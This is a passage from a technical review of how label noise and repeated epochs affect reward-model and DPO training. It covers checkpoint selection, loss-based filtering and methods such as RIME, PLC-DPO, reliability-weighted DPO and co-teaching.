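Two epochs gave the best score in four of the five settings. Some of these gains may be due to chance, since two models that Malik and colleagues list with identical settings scored 60.0 and 59.1. The largest gain, 3.5 points, is less likely to be due to chance. The second epoch also did more than make up for a learning rate that was too low, because no one-epoch run on the Tulu data with the same base model scored above 60.0.

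At the highest learning rate, each extra epoch lowered performance by about three points. Differences in learning rate may partly explain why reports about the second epoch conflict. InstructGPT's learning rate of 0.000009 lies between the rates at which a second epoch helped and the rate at which it hurt, and *Command A* used a peak of 0.00004 in its first stage. The comparison is only suggestive, because the effect of a learning rate also depends on the batch size and the model.

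The damage did not always carry over to later uses of the reward model. Malik and colleagues took the one-epoch and three-epoch models trained at the highest learning rate and used them to pick the best of 16 responses on a set of standard tasks. The average score fell from 51.5 with the one-epoch model to 48.0 with the three-epoch model. When they used the same models for reinforcement learning, the resulting language models scored almost the same, 60.7 and 60.2. A developer who needs a reward model to select responses therefore has more reason to worry about extra epochs than the reinforcement learning results suggest.

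*Beyond Binary Preferences* varied the amount of label noise, which none of these runs did, in the five-epoch experiment with random labels on HelpSteer2 described earlier. Each label is one of seven levels, from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better). A random level has the wrong sign three times in seven, so far fewer labels are reversed than replaced. The second column of the table gives the share of labels reversed among pairs that were not originally ties. RM-Bench, a second test set, varies the style and length of the responses.

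| Labels replaced | Labels reversed | RewardBench accuracy | RM-Bench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 84.3% | 65.4% |
| 25% | 11% | 80.4% | 65.5% |
| 50% | 21% | 75.7% | 62.9% |
| 75% | 32% | 72.2% | 59.7% |
| 100% | 43% | 53.2% | 45.2% |

Training for five epochs on a dataset with a fifth of its preferences reversed thus lowered the score by 8.6 points on one benchmark and 2.5 on the other. Performance did not collapse, but the experiment used a loss designed for graded labels, and the Bradley–Terry loss might do worse. The paper also reports that moving every label up or down by one level did almost no harm. That result is not evidence of robustness to flipped labels, because a one-level shift can turn a slight preference into a tie but never into the opposite preference.

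The training curves are more informative about memorization. When all the labels were random, the model's fit to them barely improved in five epochs. But HelpSteer2 has only 8,677 training pairs, so five epochs at the paper's batch size of 64 are only about 680 updates. Image networks needed several epochs before they began to fit random labels, and this model might have begun to fit them in a longer run.

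A model trained for five epochs on the original labels with the same loss predicted the exact level for 60% of its training pairs but only 30% of test pairs. Repeated passes may therefore lead a model to memorize plausible labels well before it memorizes random ones.

### Flipped labels, shortcuts or repeated responses

Overfitting after one pass has at least three possible causes. The model may be memorizing flipped labels. It may be relying more and more on shortcuts, such as scoring long answers higher. Or it may be learning to recognise particular responses, because each one appears in several comparisons or several epochs.

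An experiment could separate these causes by varying the label errors and the repetition independently. The experimenter would label each pair by choosing the response that an existing reward model scores higher, so every label starts out correct by that model's standard. In the baseline run, each response would appear in only one comparison. A second run would flip 20% of the labels. A third would keep the labels correct but build the same number of comparisons from fewer responses and shuffle them. A fourth would combine the flips with the repetition. The experimenter would train all four for five epochs and test them on clean held-out pairs after each epoch.

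If flipped labels cause the decline in held-out accuracy, the decline should appear only in the runs with flips. If repeated responses cause it, accuracy should fall even with correct labels, and earlier than in the baseline run. Detecting shortcuts requires two groups of held-out pairs, one where the longer response is better and one where the shorter response is. A growing preference for length would raise accuracy in the first group and lower it in the second. A decline in both groups in the baseline run would suggest that the model is memorizing correct labels.

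None of the studies above varied both repetition and label noise, so they do not show how much of the overfitting comes from flipped labels. InstructGPT's comparison of shuffled and grouped data varied the repetition and kept the labels the same, so wrong labels alone cannot explain the overfitting within one pass. They may still have contributed, because a response that a labeller ranked too low would have pushed the model in the wrong direction up to eight times. Malik and colleagues varied the number of epochs but trained on deliberately flipped labels for only one. *Beyond Binary Preferences* varied the noise but always trained for five epochs.

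Existing evidence suggests flipped labels are not the main cause. Verhoeven and colleagues found that counterfactual memorization was concentrated on easy pairs, whose labels are probably correct, and the InstructGPT result shows that repetition matters by itself. Cleaning the labels may therefore not make a second epoch safe.

### What a single pass provides

During the first epoch, the model computes the loss on each batch before it updates on that batch, so every loss is a held-out loss and the developer doesn't have to set any data aside. A flipped pair that conflicts with what the model has learned will have a high loss. In later epochs, the model may have memorized the flipped label, and the pair will then have a low loss and look correct.

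This only works if the pairs are new to the model. With InstructGPT's comparisons shuffled, the model could have trained on the same response seven times before the eighth comparison. Grouping the comparisons by prompt prevents this, because the model scores the whole ranking before it updates on any of it. Duplicate prompts and near-identical responses in different batches can still make the losses too low.

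The model also changes during the first pass, which affects the losses. Suppose it scores the better response in a pair half a point above the other early in the pass, and two points above it near the end. Early on, the loss would be 0.47 with a correct label and 0.97 with a flipped one. Near the end, the two losses would be 0.13 and 2.13. A single cut-off for the whole epoch would miss many flipped pairs from the early batches, so it is better to compare each loss with others from the same stage of training.

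A solution that takes more compute is to split the data in half, train one model on each half and have each model score the other half. Every pair then has a held-out loss from a fully trained model. Bai and colleagues trained two models on separate halves, but they did it to check whether reinforcement learning was exploiting errors in one of them.

Training for one epoch usually gives each pair only one loss, and a single high loss may reflect a flipped label, two responses of similar quality or an unusual but genuine preference. Early-learning regularization and many other classification methods instead use changes over the course of training. So does iterative data smoothing, a method designed for reward models, which gradually replaces the labels with the model's own predictions. To use these methods, a developer has to train for several epochs or score the same pairs repeatedly during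 the first one.

### Picking a checkpoint with noisy validation labels

A developer who trains for longer has to decide which checkpoint to keep, usually with validation labels that are as noisy as the training labels. If every validation label has the same flip rate ε, a model agrees with the recorded label when it is right and the label is clean, or when it is wrong and the label is flipped. This gives

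measured accuracy = ε + (1 − 2ε) × clean accuracy.

If 25% of validation labels are flipped, a model with 75% clean accuracy has a measured accuracy of 62.5%, and even a perfect model would reach only 75%. Measured accuracy still rises with clean accuracy at any flip rate below 50%, so the best checkpoint will still rank first given enough validation data.

However, label noise in the validation set shrinks the measured gaps between checkpoints. At a flip rate of 25%, a true difference of two points appears as one point. If two checkpoints disagree on 10% of 2,000 validation pairs, the standard error of their difference is about 0.7 points, so a one-point gap could easily be chance. Detecting a gap half as large with the same reliability takes about four times as many pairs.

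Validation loss does not have this property. For a pair with margin m measured against the clean label, reversing the label raises the loss by exactly m. The expected loss on noisy labels is therefore

noisy loss = clean loss + ε × average clean margin.

The extra term penalises models with large margins. Suppose two checkpoints both rank 90% of pairs correctly, one with margins of ±1 and the other with margins of ±2. The checkpoint with larger margins has the lower loss on clean labels (0.33 against 0.41) but the higher loss when 20% of the labels are flipped (0.65 against 0.57). Accuracy is a safer measure than loss for choosing the checkpoint that ranks best. Loss is still useful for checking whether the predicted probabilities match the recorded labels.

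Choosing the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on noisy validation labels fails when the flip rate depends on the same features that distinguish the checkpoints. Suppose the shorter response is better in 40% of the validation pairs, and annotators mislabel half of those pairs and none of the others. The overall flip rate is 20%. A checkpoint that ignores length and is right on 75% of both kinds of pair has a measured accuracy of 65%. Another checkpoint prefers long responses and is right on 90% of the pairs where the longer one is better and 45% of the rest. Its accuracy on clean labels is only 72%, compared with 75% for the first checkpoint, but its measured accuracy is 74%. More validation data with the same noise would only make the wrong choice look more certain. A few hundred carefully relabelled pairs, with enough cases where the shorter response is better, would be more useful.

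Overlap between the training and validation data causes a similar problem. If comparisons from one ranking end up in both sets, a misplaced response produces the same errors in each, and a checkpoint that has memorized them scores higher on validation. Splitting the data by prompt prevents this, but labellers' shared habits may still appear in both sets. InstructGPT's reward models, each trained on four of five groups of labellers, predicted the preferences of those labellers with 72.4% accuracy and those of the remaining group with 69.6%.

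### Stopping without validation data

Setting aside validation data also leaves less for training. *Early Stopping Against Label Noise Without Validation Data* (Yuan, Feng and Liu, 2025) proposes Label Wave, a stopping rule for classifiers that uses only the training set. After each epoch, it counts the training examples whose predicted class has changed since the previous epoch. The count falls while the network learns general patterns and its predictions settle. When the network starts to fit wrong labels, its predictions for other examples change too, and the count rises. Label Wave averages the count over the last few epochs, waits to confirm that the average has started to rise, and keeps the model from the average's first minimum.

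On CIFAR-10 with 40% label noise, the rule selected models with an average test accuracy of 81.6%, close to the 81.8% of the best epoch. Choosing the epoch with a validation set gave 80.3% when developers held out 5% of the training data and 77.4% when they held out 30%. Part of the rule's advantage comes from training on more data. A developer could also get this benefit by using validation data to choose the number of epochs and then retraining on everything.

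For a reward model, the equivalent count is the number of training pairs whose margin has changed sign. Even without averaging, the rule needs predictions from two epochs to make its first count and from a third to detect a rise. If accuracy peaks after one epoch, as it did for Verhoeven and colleagues, the rule would find the minimum too late. Counting more often during the first epoch would not solve this, because the model cannot have memorized pairs it has not yet trained on.

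Two other features of reward model training could make the rule choose the wrong epoch. Close pairs have margins near zero, so small updates can change their sign, and these changes can outnumber the ones that come from flipped labels. Many developers lower the learning rate towards the end of training, which makes predictions change less whether or not the model is memorizing, whereas Yuan and colleagues kept it fixed in their basic setup. They tested the rule on image datasets and one collection of news articles, not on comparisons. They also warn that it does not work when there is little or no label noise, because the count of changed predictions may then never rise.

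## Keeping, dropping or reversing pairs by their loss

Training for fewer epochs limits how closely a reward model fits all labels, right or wrong. Small-loss selection tries to exclude the wrong ones by training only on the pairs with the lowest losses. Other methods reverse suspect labels or give them less weight. Selection, reversal and reweighting all use the model's own scores to find wrong labels, and having only one label per comparison limits how well this can work.

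### The small-loss procedure

Han and colleagues built co-teaching on this procedure, but a single model can also use it. For a reward model it goes as follows:

1. Train on all or nearly all pairs for a warm-up period, so that the model learns the common patterns.
2. Score the responses in each new batch and compute the Bradley–Terry loss of every pair.
3. Rank the pairs in the batch by loss and update the model only on the share R with the lowest losses.
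4. Lower R over time until it matches the estimated share of correct labels. The dropped pairs stay in the dataset, so a later epoch can bring them back.

Han and colleagues keep a fraction R = 1 − τ · min(T/10, 1) of each batch, where T is the epoch and τ the estimated noise rate. With τ = 20%, they keep 90% in epoch 5 and 80% from epoch 10 on. They keep more at the start because the network hasn't yet begun to memorize wrong labels, then keep less so that they drop those labels before it does.

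This schedule doesn't fit reward models as it stands. Ten epochs on CIFAR-10 in batches of 128 take about 3,900 updates. One pass over 100,000 comparisons at the same batch size takes about 780, so a reward model's schedule has to be set in updates and reach the final share well within the first pass. Small batches are also a problem because the number of flipped pairs varies between them. At a flip rate of 20%, a batch of 64 pairs contains 13 flips on average but often as few as 10 or as many as 16. Ranking losses over a larger pool of pairs reduces this variation.

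### What a high loss means for a comparison

The Bradley–Terry loss, log(1 + exp(−m)), always falls as the margin m rises, so ranking pairs by loss is equivalent to ranking them by margin. A loss above 0.69 means only that the model scores the rejected response higher than the chosen one. Whether the label is wrong depends on how often a careful labeller would make the same choice.

Suppose the true scores of two responses differ by d > 0 and the flip rate is ε. A labeller who makes no errors still picks the lower-scoring response with probability q = 1/(1 + exp(d)). A label naming that response can arise in two ways: as a genuine choice, with probability (1 − ε)q, or as a flip of the more usual choice, with probability ε(1 − q). Since (1 − q)/q = exp(d), Bayes' rule gives

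P(flipped | label contradicts the true margin) = ε(1 − q) / [ε(1 − q) + (1 − ε)q] = 1 / (1 + ((1 − ε)/ε) · exp(−d)).

At a flip rate of 20%, the probability is 0.83 for a true margin of 3 and 0.29 for a margin of 0.5. The two explanations are equally likely when the margin d is log((1 − ε)/ε), which is 1.4 at a flip rate of 20% and 2.2 at 10%. The flip rate ε should be the rate for that kind of pair, which may be higher for close pairs than the dataset's average.

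Image classification mostly avoids this difficulty. *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion* (Gui, Wang and Tian, 2021) proves that, among examples with the same recorded label, a network that fits the noisy data as well as possible gives correctly labelled examples a lower loss than mislabelled ones. The proof assumes that each image has one true class and that correct labels are more common than any one kind of mislabelling. With two labels and a flip rate of 20%, every correct label would have a loss of 0.22 and every wrong one a loss of 1.61. This gap disappears in comparisons, because a genuine but unusual choice has exactly the same loss as a flipped label on the same pair.

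Even if a model's margins were all correct, dropping the pairs with the highest losses would therefore remove many correct labels. Suppose half the pairs in a dataset have a true margin of 3, half have a true margin of 0.5, and 20% of the labels in each half are flips. Dropping the 20% of pairs with the highest losses removes every label in the first half that contradicts the margin, which is 11.4% of the dataset. The other 8.6% are pairs from the second half whose labels also contradict the margin. Only about 12 of every 20 dropped pairs are flips, and 10% of the remaining pairs are still flips.

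Dropping pairs also distorts what the model learns from the remaining pairs. In the first half, all the remaining labels agree, so nothing limits the margin. In the second half, the remaining labels imply a margin of 0.8 instead of the true 0.5.

### The limit set by one label

Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, prove how well any method could do with one label per pair. They suppose that the method knows the true margin d and that the label is equally likely to be flipped or correct. The smallest possible error in deciding which it is, is then

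1 / (1 + exp|d|).

The best rule is to treat a label as flipped when it contradicts the margin. This rule fails exactly when the labeller's own choice was the less likely one, which happens 38% of the time at a margin of 0.5 and 5% of the time at a margin of 3.

Real flip rates are below 50%, which makes it safer to leave labels alone. The smallest possible error in judging whether a label is flipped is then the lower of the flip rate ε and 1/(1 + exp|d|), where d is the pair's margin. For a pair with a margin of 0.5 in a dataset with 20% flips, this error is 20%, the same as never calling any label flipped.

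Finding every flip in a dataset is much harder. For a large margin |d|, the probability of error on a pair is roughly exp(−|d|), so the expected number of mistakes among n pairs is about n · exp(−|d|), which falls below one only when the margins exceed log n. For 100,000 pairs, log n is 11.5, a margin at which a careful labeller would choose the lower-scoring response about once in 100,000 times. Luo and colleagues prove that margins slightly above log n are enough, and that if a fixed share of pairs has margins below some constant, the chance of finding every flip goes to zero as the dataset grows. Preference datasets contain many close pairs, so finding every flip in them is unrealistic. Collecting a second label for a doubtful pair adds information that no algorithm can extract from the first.

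### RIME: thresholds for keeping and reversing

RIME comes from preference-based reinforcement learning for simulated robots. A person compares short clips of the robot's behaviour, a reward model learns from the comparisons, and the robot trains on the model's scores. New comparisons arrive as the robot improves. Cheng, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *RIME*, sort the pairs with two thresholds on a quantity that, for an ordinary label, equals the Bradley–Terry loss:

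- Below the lower threshold, they keep the label.
- Above the upper threshold, fixed at 3 ln 10 ≈ 6.9, they reverse it. At that loss the model gives the recorded label a probability of one in a thousand.
- Between the two, they leave the pair out of that update.

The lower threshold rests on a short argument. Suppose every correctly labelled pair has a loss of at most ρ. The model then gives the correct choice a probability of at least exp(−ρ), so a flipped label has a probability of at most 1 − exp(−ρ) and a loss of at least

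−ln(1 − exp(−ρ)) ≈ −ln ρ + ρ/2.

If ρ is 0.1, every flipped label has a loss of at least 2.35. In practice, Cheng and colleagues take ρ from the largest loss among the pairs used in the previous update. They then add the standard deviation of the losses, multiplied by a factor that falls from 3 to 1 during training. This is meant to avoid rejecting correct labels just because the robot's behaviour is new to the model.

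The argument fails when correct labels include unusual choices. Such labels have losses above 0.69, and from that point the bound for flipped labels is no higher than ρ, so the losses of correct and flipped labels can overlap. Cheng and colleagues mostly avoided this in their tests, where a script always chose the clip with the higher true reward and then flipped some of its answers at random.

The table gives their results with 30% of labels flipped. The baseline is PEBBLE, the algorithm they built RIME on. The middle column adds a simpler method that drops a growing share of the highest-loss pairs, up to 30%.

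| Task | Baseline | Dropping only | RIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker (return) | 431 | 572 | 741 |
| Quadruped (return) | 125 | 295 | 301 |
| Button Press (success rate) | 22.0% | 74.1% | 80.0% |
| Hammer (success rate) | 8.6% | 37.6% | 58.5% |

On two of the four tasks, dropping the highest-loss pairs gave nearly all the improvement. RIME also includes a warm start, in which the reward model first learns to predict a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states. On Walker, removing the warm start lowered the return from 741 to 457, while removing label reversal lowered it only to 693. Reversal mattered more on Button Press, where removing it lowered the success rate from 80% to 51%.

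Cheng and colleagues also asked five students with no robotics training to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. Nearly 40% of the students' 100 answers disagreed with an expert-written reward function, but the robot trained with RIME still learned to do several backflips in a row and clearly outperformed the baseline.

Later tests, in which the errors were less random, were less favourable to RIME. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) flipped the labels of the pairs that the reward model scored closest. With 30% of labels flipped, RIME's return on HalfCheetah, a running task, was 182, compared with 473 when the flips were random. On Quadruped it was 195 instead of 313, but on Walker it rose from 363 to 498. Flips on close pairs are hard to catch because they produce only moderate losses.

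Li and colleagues then compared RIME with three algorithms that don't try to detect wrong labels. RIME came first in 6% of cases on the running task, 37% on Walker and 44% on Quadruped. An algorithm with no advantage over the other three would come first 25% of the time, so RIME did better than chance on Walker and Quadruped but much worse on the running task.

*Preference VLM* (Ghosh, Raychaudhuri and colleagues, 2025) makes use of the pairs between RIME's two thresholds instead of discarding them. It labels clips with a vision-language model, applies the same thresholds, and sends a random sample of the pairs in between to people for labelling. On robot-arm tasks, it matched or beat earlier methods with up to half as many human labels, though some of that reduction came from also adapting the vision-language model to each task.

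### PLC-DPO: a mixture of clean, flipped and tied

The two most recent methods apply to DPO, where the margin comes from the policy and a reference model. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, divide each pair among three treatments in proportion to the evidence for each. One training step works like this:

1. Compute the DPO margin m of each pair. Subtract a running average of recent margins and divide by their running standard deviation to get a standardized margin z.
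2. Compute a score for "clean" that rises with z, a score for "flipped" that falls with z, and a score for "tied" that is highest at z = 0. Convert the scores into weights that add up to one.
3. Use these weights to combine three losses: log(1 + exp(−m)) for clean, log(1 + exp(m)) for flipped and log(1 + exp|m|) for tied. The last is lowest when the margin is zero.
4. Mix the result with the ordinary DPO loss, giving the correction more influence when one treatment clearly dominates.

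The gradient computation treats the weights as constants, so a training step can't lower the loss by reclassifying a pair. Training begins with a warm-up on plain DPO.

Subtracting the average margin can move a pair towards "flipped" even though the policy agrees with its label. For example, if margins average 2 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a pair with a margin of 0.5 has z = −1.

Cho and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on UltraFeedback with PLC-DPO, then compared its answers to 80 prompts from the Vicuna benchmark with those of a DPO model trained on the original labels. PLC-DPO won 66.9%, 65.6%, 71.3% and 61.9% of comparisons at flip rates of 5%, 10%, 20% and 30%. The next best method, ROPO, which filters and down-weights pairs without reversing them, won between 55% and 65%. With so few prompts, the standard error is about five points, so PLC-DPO's lead of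 five or six points over ROPO at the two highest flip rates could be chance. PLC-DPO also won 66.9% with no added flips, so its lead over DPO doesn't depend on them.

PLC-DPO had an average win rate of 60.5% against DPO trained on the same data, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark. The runner-up averaged 55.5%. PLC-DPO's gains came from two of the four datasets. On the other two, which Cho and colleagues describe as comparatively clean, it averaged 50.6% and 50.2%, about level with DPO.

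The full method averaged 59.0% on four benchmarks. The average fell to 51.6% without the treatment of flipped pairs and to 57.6% without the treatment of tied pairs. Removing both the warm-up and the rule that limits uncertain corrections lowered it to 48.9%, below plain DPO.

With 20% of labels flipped, the average weight on "flipped" was 0.47 for pairs with flipped labels and 0.20 for the rest, so the weights do help identify flipped labels. But because 80% of pairs had unaltered labels, those pairs still received about 62% of the total weight on "flipped".

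### Reliability-weighted DPO: a learned weight for each pair

Luo and colleagues give each pair its own reliability weight w between 0 and 1 and set the probability of the recorded label to

w · σ(m) + (1 − w) · σ(−m).

A weight w of 1 gives ordinary DPO, a weight of 0.5 means the pair has no effect, and a weight of 0 reverses the label. If every pair's weight were free, training could lower the weight of any pair whose label the model contradicted instead of fitting that label, so the method adds a penalty for lowering w. The penalty rises at first and then levels off, so a label can be fully reversed with a finite penalty.

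Training starts with an ordinary DPO fit in which every pair has weight 1. The algorithm then alternates between updating the weights and training the policy with them. To update the weights, it divides the margins by a robust estimate of their spread and applies a closed-form formula. It doesn't subtract the average margin, so a negative value still means that the policy contradicts the label. A pair keeps its full weight unless the policy contradicts its label by more than a chosen threshold.

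The language-model experiments used a cut of 0.85 robust standard deviations. With those settings, a label that the policy contradicts by two standard deviations gets a weight of 0.66 after one update and settles near 0.64 if its margin stays the same. Reliability-weighted DPO can reverse a label if its weight falls below 0.5, but no weight fell that low in these experiments.

Luo and colleagues used the same 1.5-billion-parameter model as Cho and colleagues, trained it for two epochs on 19,852 UltraFeedback comparisons, and repeated each run with three random seeds. They used a reward model to judge answers to 2,000 prompts. The table gives win rates against DPO trained on unaltered labels. The robust DPO baseline corrects the loss using the true flip rate.

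| Method | No added flips | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 50.0% | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Robust DPO | – | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| PLC-DPO | 53.8% | 53.7% | 54.2% | 54.0% |
| Reliability-weighted DPO | 52.8% | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Reliability-weighted DPO and PLC-DPO both held their win rates while DPO lost a third of its wins, but it is less clear that they did so by finding flipped labels. Reliability-weighted DPO reduced the weight of only 30–31% of the flipped pairs, along with 11–13% of the correct ones. At a flip rate of 20%, that is about 6 flipped pairs and 10 correct ones in every 100. PLC-DPO's corrections were no better targeted than chance when Luo and colleagues recomputed them on the final model, yet its win rates were just as high. Cho and colleagues found better targeting when they measured it during training, perhaps because the policy had not yet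 fitted the flipped labels.

Some of the benefit may come from limiting large margins in general, which would also explain why both methods beat DPO even when no label flips were added. Their accuracy on clean preference labels fell slightly, so these results are not evidence that either method would make a reward model rank responses better.

Luo and colleagues found similar results in simulations, where they generated comparisons from a linear reward with known weights and tuned every method on clean validation data. With random flips, reliability-weighted DPO cut the relative error in the estimated weights from 0.63 to 0.38. But the angle between the estimated and true weights, which determines how the model ranks responses, fell only from 0.383 to 0.378, compared with 0.150 when the labels were correct. The method mostly corrected the size of the margins, which random flips shrink.

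It identified flips well only when they were obvious. In simulations where flips occurred only on pairs with true margins of at least 3.5, it flagged 95% of the flips and 0.8% of the correct labels.

### Signs that selection is going wrong

Selection by loss can discard hard examples whose labels are correct. A model that has learned to favour long answers gives a high loss to pairs in which the annotator rightly preferred the short one. Dropping those pairs strengthens the bias, and the next round of selection then drops more of them. One sign of this is a difference between the dropped and kept pairs in length, source or number of refusals. The held-out test for a growing length preference, described earlier, would also reveal it. Relabelling about 200 dropped pairs is a more direct check. If far fewer of them are wrong than the formula above predicts, the procedure is removing difficult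 examples rather than errors.

A warm-up model that has learned the wrong pattern is harder to correct. Luo and colleagues point out that when flips depend on a feature of the responses, even a minority of them can turn the initial DPO fit in the wrong direction, and their method then stays near that fit. When they simulated such flips, the angle error was 0.591 for DPO, 0.566 for reliability-weighted DPO and 0.153 for a model trained on correct labels. Li and colleagues saw a related problem in SURF, a robot-learning algorithm that labels extra pairs with its own reward model. It was often the worst of the four algorithms they compared, possibly because it multiplied its own mistakes.

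A longer warm-up helps if the model is undertrained, but not if the errors follow a pattern. With 20% of labels flipped, Cho and colleagues extended the warm-up from 7% to 30% of training and the average win rate on three benchmarks rose from 71.0% to 73.6%, but the correction's ability to pick out flipped labels barely changed. Gui and colleagues trained image networks on 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of a noisy dataset, and the networks trained on more data were better at separating correct labels from wrong ones. For a reward model, this favours starting selection late in the first pass or scoring the pairs with a separate model trained on other data.

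A fixed loss threshold also drops more pairs as margins grow. Suppose a developer drops every pair with a loss above 2, which corresponds to a margin below −1.85. A pair with a margin of −1 is kept. If further training triples every margin, the same pair has a margin of −3 and is dropped, although the model ranks the pairs as before. Down-weighting or dropping labels the model contradicts makes the remaining labels more consistent, which increases the margins further. A steady rise in the share of suspect pairs is therefore more likely to reflect growing margins than newly discovered errors.

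Keeping a fixed share of each batch avoids the drift, and so does standardizing the margins, as PLC-DPO and reliability-weighted DPO do. RIME uses an upper threshold of 6.9 in robot tasks, where a pair's score difference adds up over 50 time steps and can reach 100. The same threshold would reverse almost no pairs in a language reward model whose margins rarely pass 3.

The flip-probability formula is also sensitive to the size of the margins. If an overconfident model estimates a true margin of 0.5 as 1.5, the estimated probability that a contradicted label is flipped rises from 0.29 to 0.53. A model that has fitted noisy labels well underestimates the margins. At a flip rate of 20%, it learns a margin of 1.2 where the true one is 3, so the formula gives 0.45 instead of 0.83. A developer should calibrate the margins on held-out pairs and correct for the flip rate before treating the formula's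 result as a probability.

### One loss or an average of several

A pair's loss also varies from epoch to epoch as the model's parameters change. Gui and colleagues found that the losses of individual images fluctuated widely, but the average over the epochs so far was consistently lower for the correctly labelled image they plotted than for the mislabelled one. They therefore train on the whole noisy dataset first, recording each example's loss after every epoch, and then train on the examples with the lowest average loss.

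To compare selection methods, they made each keep the same share of the data and measured how many of the selected labels were correct.

| Dataset and noise | Co-teaching | Lowest average loss |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 50% of labels redrawn at random | 92.3% | 94.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 40% changed to the next class | 81.4% | 84.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 80% of labels redrawn at random | 33.4% | 65.1% |

The improvement is small at moderate noise levels and large at extreme levels that have no counterpart in comparisons. Selecting separately within each class helped further when some classes had more errors than others. Swapping the two responses in a comparison also swaps their labels, so the nearest equivalent for a reward model would be to rank pairs by loss within each data source or type of prompt.

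Averaging a pair's loss over epochs can also help identify a flipped pair after the model has memorized it. Suppose a flipped pair has margins of −2, 0.5 and 2 after three epochs, and a close but correctly labelled pair has margins of 0.3, 0.8 and 1.2. After the third epoch the flipped pair has the lower loss, 0.13 against 0.26, so selection by current loss would favour it. Selection by average loss would favour the correct pair, whose average is 0.40 against 0.91 for the flipped pair.

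A single training pass gives only one loss per pair, so there is nothing to average. A developer could save several checkpoints during the pass and score each pair only with those saved before the model trained on it, but the earliest pairs would have few useful scores. The developer could instead extend the split-data method from two models to several and average the scores from the models that did not train on a given pair. This treats all pairs alike but takes more compute. In both cases, averaging removes only the fluctuations in the model. The labeller's choice is still a single draw, so for a pair with a true margin of 0.5, the probability of a flip would be 0.29 even if the model's estimate did not fluctuate at all.

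## Letting several reward models choose data for one another

A reward model that selects its own training pairs does so using what it has already learned, including its mistakes. Co-teaching is meant to avoid this by having two models select pairs for each other. Training a second model roughly doubles the compute, and the exchange only helps if the two models make different mistakes.

### Confirmation bias and the co-teaching algorithm

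Confirmation bias affects both the pairs a model drops and the pairs it keeps. A model that favours long answers drops correctly labelled pairs in which the shorter answer won. It also keeps pairs wrongly labelled in favour of the longer answer, because their losses are low. Training on these pairs makes the model more likely to repeat both mistakes.

Han and colleagues interrupt this loop with a small change to small-loss selection. For each batch:

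1. Two networks, A and B, each compute the loss of every example.
2. Each network selects the share R of the batch with the lowest losses.
3. A updates on the examples that B selected, and B updates on the examples that A selected.

The networks have the same architecture but different random starting weights, so at first they make different mistakes. When A selects an example with a wrong label, B trains on it and A does not. If B hasn't learned the same wrong pattern, its loss on that example will probably still be high later, so B won't select it for A.

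The table compares the test accuracy of co-teaching and self-paced MentorNet on CIFAR-10 to show what the exchange adds. In self-paced MentorNet, one network trains on its own small-loss examples.

| Wrong labels | Ordinary training | Self-selection | Co-teaching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, spread over all classes | 76.3% | 80.8% | 82.3% |
| 50%, spread over all classes | 48.9% | 71.1% | 74.0% |
| 45%, all in one other class | 49.5% | 58.1% | 72.6% |

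When the wrong labels for a class came from many other classes, most of the improvement came from selecting data, and exchanging the selections added two or three points. The exchange mattered much more when all the wrong labels for a class came from one other class. Preference comparisons are closer to the second case, because the only possible wrong label is the other response.

### One batch of ten pairs

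The losses below are made up. Three of the ten labels are flipped, and each model selects the seven pairs with the lowest losses. Model A favours long answers. In pair 7 the annotator rightly preferred the shorter answer, and in pair 8 the flipped label wrongly marks the longer answer as better.

| Pair | Label | Loss in A | Loss in B | A passes to B | B passes to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | correct | 0.05 | 0.08 | yes | yes |
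| 2 | correct | 0.10 | 0.06 | yes | yes |
| 3 | correct | 0.15 | 0.22 | yes | yes |
| 4 | correct | 0.20 | 0.13 | yes | yes |
| 5 | correct | 0.31 | 0.40 | yes | yes |
| 6 | correct | 0.47 | 0.35 | yes | yes |
| 7 | correct | 1.70 | 0.55 | no | yes |
| 8 | flipped | 0.40 | 1.50 | yes | no |
| 9 | flipped | 2.10 | 1.30 | no | no |
| 10 | flipped | 2.60 | 2.90 | no | no |

If each model trained on its own selection, A would train on pair 8 and not on pair 7. When the models exchange selections, A trains on pair 7, which counteracts its bias toward length, and B trains on the flipped pair 8.

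With or without the exchange, one model trains on seven correct labels and the other on six, so this batch is no cleaner. B's update on pair 8 is even larger than A's would have been. A pair's weight in the gradient is 1 − exp(−loss), which is 0.78 for pair 8 in B and would have been 0.33 in A. The exchange helps in later batches, because A doesn't train on its own mistake and become more confident in it.

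Two findings from image classification fit this account. Han and colleagues found that on handwritten digits with evenly spread errors, self-selection and co-teaching selected equally clean labels, but co-teaching reached slightly higher test accuracy. *Robust Collaborative Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) found that gradients from wrong labels accumulated more slowly under co-teaching than under self-selection.

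The exchange can exclude a pair with a flipped label when both models contradict that label, as with pairs 9 and 10, which neither model selects. But if both models had favoured long answers, both would have selected pair 8 and dropped pair 7, and exchanging their selections would have changed nothing.

### Collaborative Reward Modeling

In *Two Minds Better Than One*, Zhang, Jing and colleagues (2025) adapt co-teaching to reward models and call the method Collaborative Reward Modeling (CRM). They first trained a reward model on HH-RLHF for several epochs and recorded each pair's loss after every epoch. They then sorted the pairs into three groups. "Robust" pairs have a low average loss that varies little, "non-robust" pairs have a high average loss, and "ambiguous" pairs have a loss that varies widely, with predictions close to chance.

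They then trained separate reward models on the half of the data with the lowest average loss, the half with the highest, and the half with the most variable loss, and used each model to train a chatbot. The low-loss half produced a better chatbot than the full dataset did.

The groups are only a rough guide to which labels are wrong. In one "non-robust" pair, a new cat owner asks what they need, and the annotator preferred a reply asking what the owner wants to know over a longer one that begins with advice. The annotator may have made a mistake or may simply prefer short replies. A variable loss can also indicate memorization. In the earlier three-epoch example, the losses of the memorized flipped pair have a standard deviation of 0.87, compared with 0.12 for the correctly labelled pair.

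CRM itself uses only the current loss. One epoch works as follows:

1. Score all training pairs and sort them from the largest margin to the smallest, so that training moves from easy pairs to hard ones. This is meant to keep the two models at a similar level.
2. Take the next batch of 64 pairs. Each model drops a fixed share of them, those with the highest losses, and selects the rest.
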